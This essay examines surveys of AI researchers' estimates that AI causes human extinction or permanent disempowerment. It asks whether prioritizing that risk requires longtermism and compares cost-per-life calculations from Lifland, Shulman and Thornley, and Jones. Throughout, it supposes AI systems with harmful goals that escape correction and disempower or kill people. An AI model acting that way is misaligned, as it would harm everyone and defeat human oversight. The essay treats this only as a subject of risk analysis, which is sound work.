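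| 75 researchers, 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe at any time | 10% |
| The same 75 researchers | AI causes an existential catastrophe within 50 years | 5% |

Longtermist values alone don't explain the higher estimates, although longtermism is common in these circles. Two people who agree about how AI will develop and what people will do about it should give the same chance of extinction, even if one cares about the next million years and the other only about people alive today. They would disagree about how much the risk matters.

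Values can influence estimates indirectly, for example by affecting what people read and whose opinions they trust. Estimates can also influence values. A student who concludes that AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason to work in AI safety, and may first hear of longtermism from colleagues there.

The groups also differ in ways unrelated to values. In 2026, the median leader gave a 50 percent chance that AGI, defined as AI able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, would exist by 2033. In 2023, ESPAI respondents collectively gave the same chance to HLMI by 2047 and to the automation of all occupations by 2116. People who expect very capable AI within seven years have more reason to fear a disaster this century. The leaders also answered more than two years later, and their question included nuclear war and pandemics. One of the organizers accepted a critic's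 description of the guest list as heavily selected for agreement with views common in effective altruism.

Field's small group of safety researchers also differed from the academics on factual questions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they rated the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs" 1.29 on average, compared with 2.93 among academics. They were also more inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57 versus 2.40). Such beliefs could explain higher estimates of risk even if both groups had the same values.

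Bensinger's question was longtermist because it asked how much value the future would lose. One respondent pointed out that it might cover a future that is far better than the present but worse than it could have been. Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive would not consider that future a catastrophe.

Estimates also vary widely among people who presumably have similar values. In Bensinger's survey, the average answer to the question in the table was about 80 percent among the five people who gave MIRI as their employer and about 21 percent among those at OpenAI. The existential-risk specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 4.75 percent for extinction from AI, close to ESPAI's 5 percent. If longtermist values were enough to produce high estimates, the specialists' answers should have been much higher.

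None of these surveys seems to have asked about moral views either, so that these groups are longtermist is also an inference, though a safer one. Some leaders' comments in 2026 suggest that they think in longtermist terms. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that a future without humans in charge might not be bad.

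### Questions that would classify respondents

A single question would not be enough to identify longtermists, because people can accept longtermist ideas without calling themselves longtermists, and can care about humanity's survival without caring about each future person. The table lists five possible questions.

| Possible question | What it would distinguish |
|---|---|
| Have you heard of longtermism, and do you consider yourself a longtermist? | people who use the label from people who don't |
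| If you could be certain of either result, would you save 1,000 people today or 1,000 people in 500 years? | caring less about later people from doubting that anyone can help them |
| Which is the bigger difference: between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, or between that war and one that kills everyone? | people who think extinction is especially bad because it ends humanity's future from those who mainly count deaths |
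| Would you give AI safety research the same priority if only the interests of people alive today counted? | people whose support depends on future generations from people whose support doesn't |
| Have you taken part in effective altruism groups or events? | social ties from moral views |

The question about the two wars comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone was far greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent. It is easy to ask about effective altruism, as the 2022 tournament showed, but many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare and are not longtermists.

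These questions should come at the end of the survey so that they can't influence the risk estimates. If the same people answered both sets of questions, AI Impacts could compare longtermists with others in the same profession. That would be a much better test of whether values affect the estimates than comparing machine-learning researchers with the guests at a summit, although people with different values might still have read different things about AI.

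Even then, the answers could be hard to interpret. A computer-vision researcher who has never heard of longtermism might give AI a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and say she wants much more safety research because she wants humanity to survive. She might choose to save 1,000 people today over 1,000 people in 500 years, because she feels she owes more to people alive now. Yet she might also agree with Parfit that the death of the last 1 percent would be the greatest loss, because it would end science, music and her own family.

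A researcher may fear extinction partly because it would destroy a future that nobody alive today will see, yet not treat the lives of people not yet born as a key moral priority. A survey that asked only about the label would count her as a non-longtermist, which is probably correct by the usual definition. If many respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) resemble her, most of them are not longtermists, but their concern about extinction isn't only about people alive today.

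## Whether the answers show that priority does not require longtermism

The argument from the surveys has four premises:

1. The typical machine-learning researcher thinks there is a substantial risk that AI will cause human extinction.
2. Most researchers want society to give AI safety research more priority.
3. Most researchers are not longtermists.
4. Researchers want more safety research because of the risk of extinction.

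The conclusion is that people can give priority to this risk without accepting longtermism.

ESPAI directly supports the claim that most researchers want more safety research. It also supports the claim about risk, provided that "extinction" includes permanent disempowerment and similarly bad outcomes. The conclusion that priority does not require longtermism also depends on the claim that the researchers have other motives, which has the least evidence. Few respondents would probably call themselves longtermists, but nobody has asked them.

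Most researchers could hold each of three opinions without most of them holding all three. At least 28 percent of the 2023 respondents both saw a substantial risk and wanted more safety research. If no more than a tenth of respondents were longtermists, at least 18 percent fit all of the first three premises. If as many as 40 percent were longtermists, the minimum falls to zero, although the real overlap is probably much larger.

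A person who rejects longtermism may still care about the future. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, cite an experiment in which 23 percent of participants judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the experimenters prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. If machine-learning researchers are similar, many who are not longtermists may want to prevent extinction partly for the sake of later generations. The surveys could then show that priority doesn't require longtermism, but not that it requires no concern for the future.

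### Whether fear of extinction is the reason

ESPAI's definition of safety research includes work on biased or unreliable systems as well as on extinction, and none of the questions shown to all respondents cover their reasons for wanting more of it. If a researcher wants more safety research only because of deepfakes, her answers do not support the argument, however high her estimate of extinction risk.

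Many researchers presumably have several reasons for wanting more safety research. Suppose a researcher worries about biased hiring software, chatbots that leak private data, and extinction. She would still want more safety research if she learned that AI could never cause extinction, but she might want it just as much if extinction were the only danger. In that case, the risk of extinction is enough to motivate her, and she is a genuine example of what the argument is meant to establish. Another researcher might give the same answers but lose interest once the everyday problems were solved, and we can't distinguish the two using ESPAI.

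Between 2016 and 2022 support for more safety research grew by 19 points, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome didn't change. Over the next year the mean probability fell by about a third, but support did not fall. This hints that fear of extinction isn't the main reason for that support, since the two would probably have moved together if it were.

This is weak evidence against the premise, because people can want more work on a danger without thinking the danger has grown. They may now think the work is more useful. The share who rated work on the alignment problem above other work in AI roughly quadrupled between 2016 and 2023. A researcher who gave extinction a 5 percent chance in both years could have answered "about the same" in 2016, when it was unclear what to study, and "much more" in 2023, when there were large language models to study.

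There is also reason to think the premise is true of some researchers. Anyone who sincerely believes that AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone has an obvious motive for wanting more research on how to prevent it. Hundreds of respondents gave such answers and wanted more research, and it would be odd if almost none of them wanted it for that reason. On the other hand, only 3.4 percent of the answers in the University College London survey named existential risk as the top worry about AI. The premise is probably true of a sizable minority, but the surveys don't establish that it is true of a majority.

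AI Impacts could test how much of the support for safety research depends on the possibility that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment. It could split respondents randomly, as it does to study wording, and ask one half how much priority safety research should have. It could ask the other half the same question after telling them to assume that AI cannot cause either outcome, and then compare the answers.

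### More than now, or more than anything else

The claim that giving priority to extinction risk from AI does not require longtermism has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that a person who isn't a longtermist can want the world to do more about the risk than it does now. The strong reading is that such a person can rank the risk above other problems, such as malaria, pandemics or climate change, and put money or a career into it ahead of them.

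One person who wants more AI safety research because she fears that AI will kill her children is enough to prove that someone can prioritize this research without relying on longtermism. The surveys add some evidence that such people are common among those who know the technology.

ESPAI provides almost no evidence for the strong conclusion, because it includes no question comparing AI with pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel attributed about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe to AI, assuming rapid progress. But this is an estimate of likelihood, and a less likely danger can still deserve more money if it is cheaper to reduce.

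In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that seems to supply the missing comparison. Its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike ESPAI's question about safety research, the statement is explicitly about extinction.

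The signatories volunteered, and nobody recorded who read the statement and declined to sign. If 500 members of a field of 20,000 sign, the other 19,500 may reject the statement, agree with it but dislike open letters, or never have seen it, so agreement in the field could be 5 percent or 95 percent. A signature also doesn't show how strongly someone agrees or why, and some signatories may well have been longtermists. The word "alongside" doesn't rank AI against pandemics either.

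The statement shows that some eminent researchers publicly support the idea. Grace and colleagues cite it as one of several warnings from prominent people and argue that their own survey results show the concern is widespread in the field. The survey is better evidence of how widespread it is, because the statement's organizers chose whom to invite. Pollsters have already asked American voters whether they agree with the statement, and AI Impacts could ask a random sample of researchers the same question. Asking them to divide a fixed budget between AI, pandemics and malaria would be more informative.

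### A calculation for people alive today

The answers don't show whether someone who isn't a longtermist *should* give priority to extinction risk from AI. Researchers might give it priority for bad reasons, or neglect it even though the case for it is good. They know a lot about AI but have no special knowledge of what a malaria program achieves. To judge what would be reasonable, we need to know the probability of extinction, how much a program could reduce it, and what the program would cost. The surveys can help only with the probability.

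ESPAI's median of 5 percent includes disempowerment, so suppose that half of it, 2.5 percent, is the chance that AI literally kills everyone. Suppose also that some program removes one hundredth of that risk. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

0.025 × 0.01 × 8,200,000,000 = 2,050,000

Replacing 2.5 percent with the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent gives a result of about 312,000. Both results count only people alive now.

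Whether 2 million lives is a lot depends on what the program costs. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) tried to work this out in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. Lifland relied on an estimate by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1 percent. That comes to $3 billion over an assumed 30 years. For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that programs such as handing out malaria nets save a life for about $4,500.

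| Chance of extinction from AI | Expected lives saved | Cost per life at $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (half of ESPAI's median) | 2,050,000 | about $1,500 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 312,000 | about $9,600 |
| 1 in 30 million (graduates answering in odds) | about 3 | about $1 billion |

If the risk estimate is 2.5 percent, saving a life through the AI program costs a third as much as saving one with malaria nets, but if it is 0.38 percent, it costs twice as much. The strong conclusion therefore depends on which group's estimate a person trusts, even if everyone agrees about the value of the work.

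The calculation also overstates the AI program's cost-effectiveness because it ignores when the catastrophe would happen. A commenter on Lifland's essay pointed out that over a century, people who were not alive at the start gradually replace those who were. Suppose people alive today will live another 45 years on average and the catastrophe is equally likely to come at any time in the next 100 years. Then only about 45 percent of them would still be alive when it came. The 2 million lives fall to about 920,000, and the cost rises to roughly $3,300 per life, not far below that of the nets. Those victims would also be older, so they would lose fewer years of life. If the danger is concentrated in the next twenty years, this correction is much smaller.

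Lifland used the philosopher Toby Ord's 10 percent risk estimate and calculated a cost per life saved of $375 for AI, $1,000 for preventing extreme pandemics, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war and the equivalent of $450 for improving the lives of farm animals. Lifland thought these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, and so regarded the options as about equally good for someone who ignores future people. In Lifland's view, such a person could reasonably work on AI but might need some concern for future generations to rank it clearly first.

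The weakest estimate is how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of extinction, which no one has measured. Luke Muehlhauser, discussing Lifland's figures on Twitter, thought that AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours had estimated, given the projects available to fund. Another reader thought that the first billion dollars might be very effective, but that the world would probably spend tens of billions over the following decades, and an additional donation would then achieve perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much. If it achieves a tenth as much, the cost rises from $1,500 to $15,000, and malaria nets become more cost-effective.

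### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments usually judge a measure by whether it is worth more to their own citizens than it costs, rather than by comparing it with the best charities in the world. Shulman and Thornley find that, by this cost-benefit standard, the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI (10 percent), engineered pandemics (3 percent) and nuclear war (5 percent) to get a 17 percent chance of such an event within a century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

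Their proposed program includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and work on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. The rest of the calculation has four steps:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population, so this reduction saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
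- American agencies put a value on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for them. At the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, $7 million per life, the saving is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years, the highest rate that the agencies use, reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, which leaves $517 billion.

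The benefit exceeds the cost even without counting anyone born later. Shulman and Thornley think half a percentage point is a better estimate of the effect. Using that estimate and less cautious values for the other numbers, they conclude that the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the program, and most of the money goes to pandemics, so a good result for the whole package doesn't prove that the AI part is worth funding. By their figures, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $517 billion to Americans alive today, so $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk by about 0.002 points, or one chance in 50,000. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, spread evenly over the years to 2100, comes to about 0.05 points per decade, and the AI work would have to remove about 4 percent of that. If the estimate is 2.5 percent,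 the work would have to remove only 0.6 percent of the risk per decade. The case for a government to fund the AI work is therefore fairly secure at the higher estimate and plausible at the lower one.

This supports the weak conclusion much better than the strong one. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, so at $400 billion the package costs up to $80,000 per life. That is a good price for a government that pays $7 million to save an American, but not for a donor who can save a life for $4,500. Lifland likewise objects that people deciding where to give or work should compare AI with the best opportunities anywhere, not with what the American government will pay.

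The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its economic output to deal with a disease that had a death rate of around 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. In Jones's model, people choose between consuming their income and spending part of it to reduce a one-time risk of extinction about ten years away. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of national output every year is worthwhile even without counting future generations. With a 1 percent risk and middling assumptions about everything else, the best share to spend is 15.8 percent.

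Jones cites the ESPAI estimates as a sign that experts take the risk seriously, but the model's 1 percent applies to roughly a decade, whereas ESPAI's questions cover a century or have no limit. That difference matters, because in Jones's baseline the first dollar is worth spending only if

6.9 × 0.5 × 120 × (risk of extinction) > 1

Here 6.9 measures how fast spending works, 0.5 is the largest share of the risk that spending could remove, and 120 is the value of an average person's remaining life after the ten years, measured in years of consumption. The condition holds when the risk is above about 0.24 percent per decade. A risk of 2.5 percent spread evenly to 2100 is about 0.32 percent per decade, and optimal spending in the model is then about 3 percent of output. The superforecasters' 0.05 percent per decade is far below the threshold, so optimal spending is zero. Jones acknowledges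 that low risk combined with ineffective countermeasures leads to this result.

Jones's baseline assumes a much smaller effect of spending on risk than the estimate that Lifland used. In the model, spending a whole year of American output removes a quarter of the total risk, so $3 billion removes about 0.004 percent of it. According to 80,000 Hours, the same sum would remove 1 percent, about 270 times as much. By comparison, 2.5 percent is less than seven times the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, so for this argument disagreement about what safety research can achieve may matter more than disagreement about the risk.

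### Where longtermism changes the answer

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, argues that longtermists and thoughtful people who care mainly about the near future rarely disagree in practice. If powerful AI is likely within a few decades, it might kill "you and everyone you know". People don't need a theory about the year 30,000 to want to prevent that, and starting with one invites objections unrelated to whether AI is dangerous.

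Alexander admits that the two views can rank options differently, and gives an example in which someone must choose between lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only people alive at the time should be indifferent. A longtermist would strongly prefer to remove the risk of war. But nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty, and Alexander doubts that real choices are often so evenly balanced.

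Lifland's figures suggest that several causes may come out within a factor of ten of each other. When they are that close, adding the value of future generations can easily move AI from the middle of the list to the top. Alexander replied that longtermism is only one of many questions that such rough figures leave open. Another, he said, is whether extinction would count as good for farm animals because it would end their suffering. He also wrote that whatever longtermism he has rests on the feeling that extinction would be especially bad, even compared with billions of deaths. Many people who would never call themselves longtermists probably share that feeling.

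The philosopher William MacAskill, one of longtermism's founders, answered Alexander that any agreement between the two views is fragile. If AI progress slowed, people who had come to the subject out of fear for their own lives would lose interest. MacAskill also worried that they might draw the opposite conclusion from the one Alexander wanted. Safe and powerful AI could bring enormous benefits to people now alive, perhaps including much longer lives, so someone who cares only about those people and considers the risk small may want AI as soon as possible.

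Delay is a serious problem for the argument from the surveys. A person of 70 who hopes that AI will cure cancer loses a great deal from a ten-year delay, while a longtermist loses almost nothing if humanity gets the same benefits ten years later. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, it can be worth accepting a fairly large chance that AI kills everyone. In the 2023 survey, more respondents wanted faster progress than slower, although most wanted more safety research. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it appeals to people who think this way, but a long pause does not.

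Shulman and Thornley expect policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk almost as much as strongly longtermist ones. The cheapest ways of reducing it, including AI safety research, already pass a cost-benefit test, and later measures add less because earlier ones have removed part of the danger. They think longtermists would still fund measures too expensive to pass that test, and would move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemic risk because a nuclear war is likely to leave survivors who can rebuild.

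They would also pay for refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and restart civilization. Such shelters would save few of the people now alive, so ordinary analysis gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should take account of what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If each American would give $5 a year for humanity's long-term future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

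They add that a government acting on strong longtermism would have to accept almost any sacrifice by the present generation for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, which voters would not tolerate. So even longtermists have a reason to argue in terms of people alive today when they address governments.

### Distrust of small probabilities

Many people object to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives. These arguments imply that if trillions of future people count, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them can outweigh a certain benefit now.

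The calculation for present people is less exposed to this objection because at most 8.2 billion lives are at stake. A program that removes one hundredth of a 2.5 percent risk has a 1 in 4,000 chance of preventing extinction. With the superforecasters' estimate, the chance is about 1 in 26,000. Safety policy ordinarily deals with probabilities of this size. For example, the case for seat belts isn't considered exotic, although the roughly 41,000 road deaths in the United States each year amount to a risk of only about 1 in 8,000 per person.

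The chance that one person makes the difference is much smaller. If 1,000 researchers carry out the program, each has about a 1 in 4 million chance of doing the work that prevents extinction. Alexander doubts that anyone can calculate such numbers reliably. Lifland answers that tiny probabilities are unavoidable, since a single day of work by an average safety researcher must have a tiny effect, whether or not we can estimate it. Voters and blood donors are in a similar position, and it would be strange to call every small contribution to a large, worthwhile program pointless.

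A better reason for distrust is that the starting probability might be wrong by a huge factor. At the college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million, the program would save about three people. Someone who can't tell whether that or 2.5 percent is closer to the truth could give each a 50 percent chance, and the average would be 1.25 percent, enough to save about a million lives. The result is negligible only if a person is nearly certain that the high estimates are wrong. But the highest estimate dominates this kind of average, and a person may reasonably decide that some estimates deserve no weight.

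### How accurate the researchers' forecasts have been

The respondents' record on forecasts that events have since tested is one guide to how much weight their risk estimates deserve. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. The task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

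Respondents thought this was among the hardest tasks on the list. They gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033, but not this one. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve such a problem. In their ordering of the forecasts, the problem comes after HLMI, which respondents gave an even chance of arriving by 2047.

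In November 2026, about three years after the survey, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI Impacts' wording excludes human help, so an AI-assisted proof may not strictly meet the condition. Even so, the researchers expected mathematics to progress far more slowly than it did.

A single surprise can't show that the forecasts are bad in general. A person who gives an event an even chance by about 2050 also gives it some chance by 2026, and with 39 tasks a few should arrive early. The changes have not all gone in the same direction, since respondents in the later waves gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had already included in 2016. In 2016, respondents collectively gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive, which was the outcome they had considered more likely. Some tasks are also hard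 to score because the organizers kept them on the list whether or not they thought AI could already do them.

Other forecasters have also underestimated AI. According to Shulman and Thornley, a group of forecasters predicted in August 2021 how AI would perform on four tests of ability. By June 2022, results on two of the four fell outside the range to which the group's combined forecast had given a 90 percent chance.

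A mistake about what AI can do is not necessarily a mistake about how dangerous it is. An engineer in 1890 who thought that airplanes were a century away would have been wrong, but that would not have been evidence about how often airplanes would crash. Respondents to ESPAI's five-outcome question are supposed to assume that HLMI will exist, so their answers could be right even if their dates are decades off. The danger depends on whether AI systems will have harmful goals, whether people will notice in time and whether governments and companies will react sensibly, and an AI's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence about any of these.

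The errors about dates could still affect the risk indirectly. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. If that forecast underestimates the speed of progress as much as the one about mathematics did, people will have less time to find and correct mistakes, and the risk may be higher than respondents thought. Faster progress may instead give safety researchers better tools, and the risk may be lower.

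Earlier dates have a clearer effect on the calculation for people alive today. If the dangerous period comes in the 2030s rather than the 2060s, most people now living will still be alive, so the calculation needs almost no correction for those who die of other causes first. Someone who accepts the researchers' 5 percent estimate but no longer trusts their dates therefore has more reason to worry about the present generation. However, the researchers' poor record on dates is also a reason to trust the 5 percent less.
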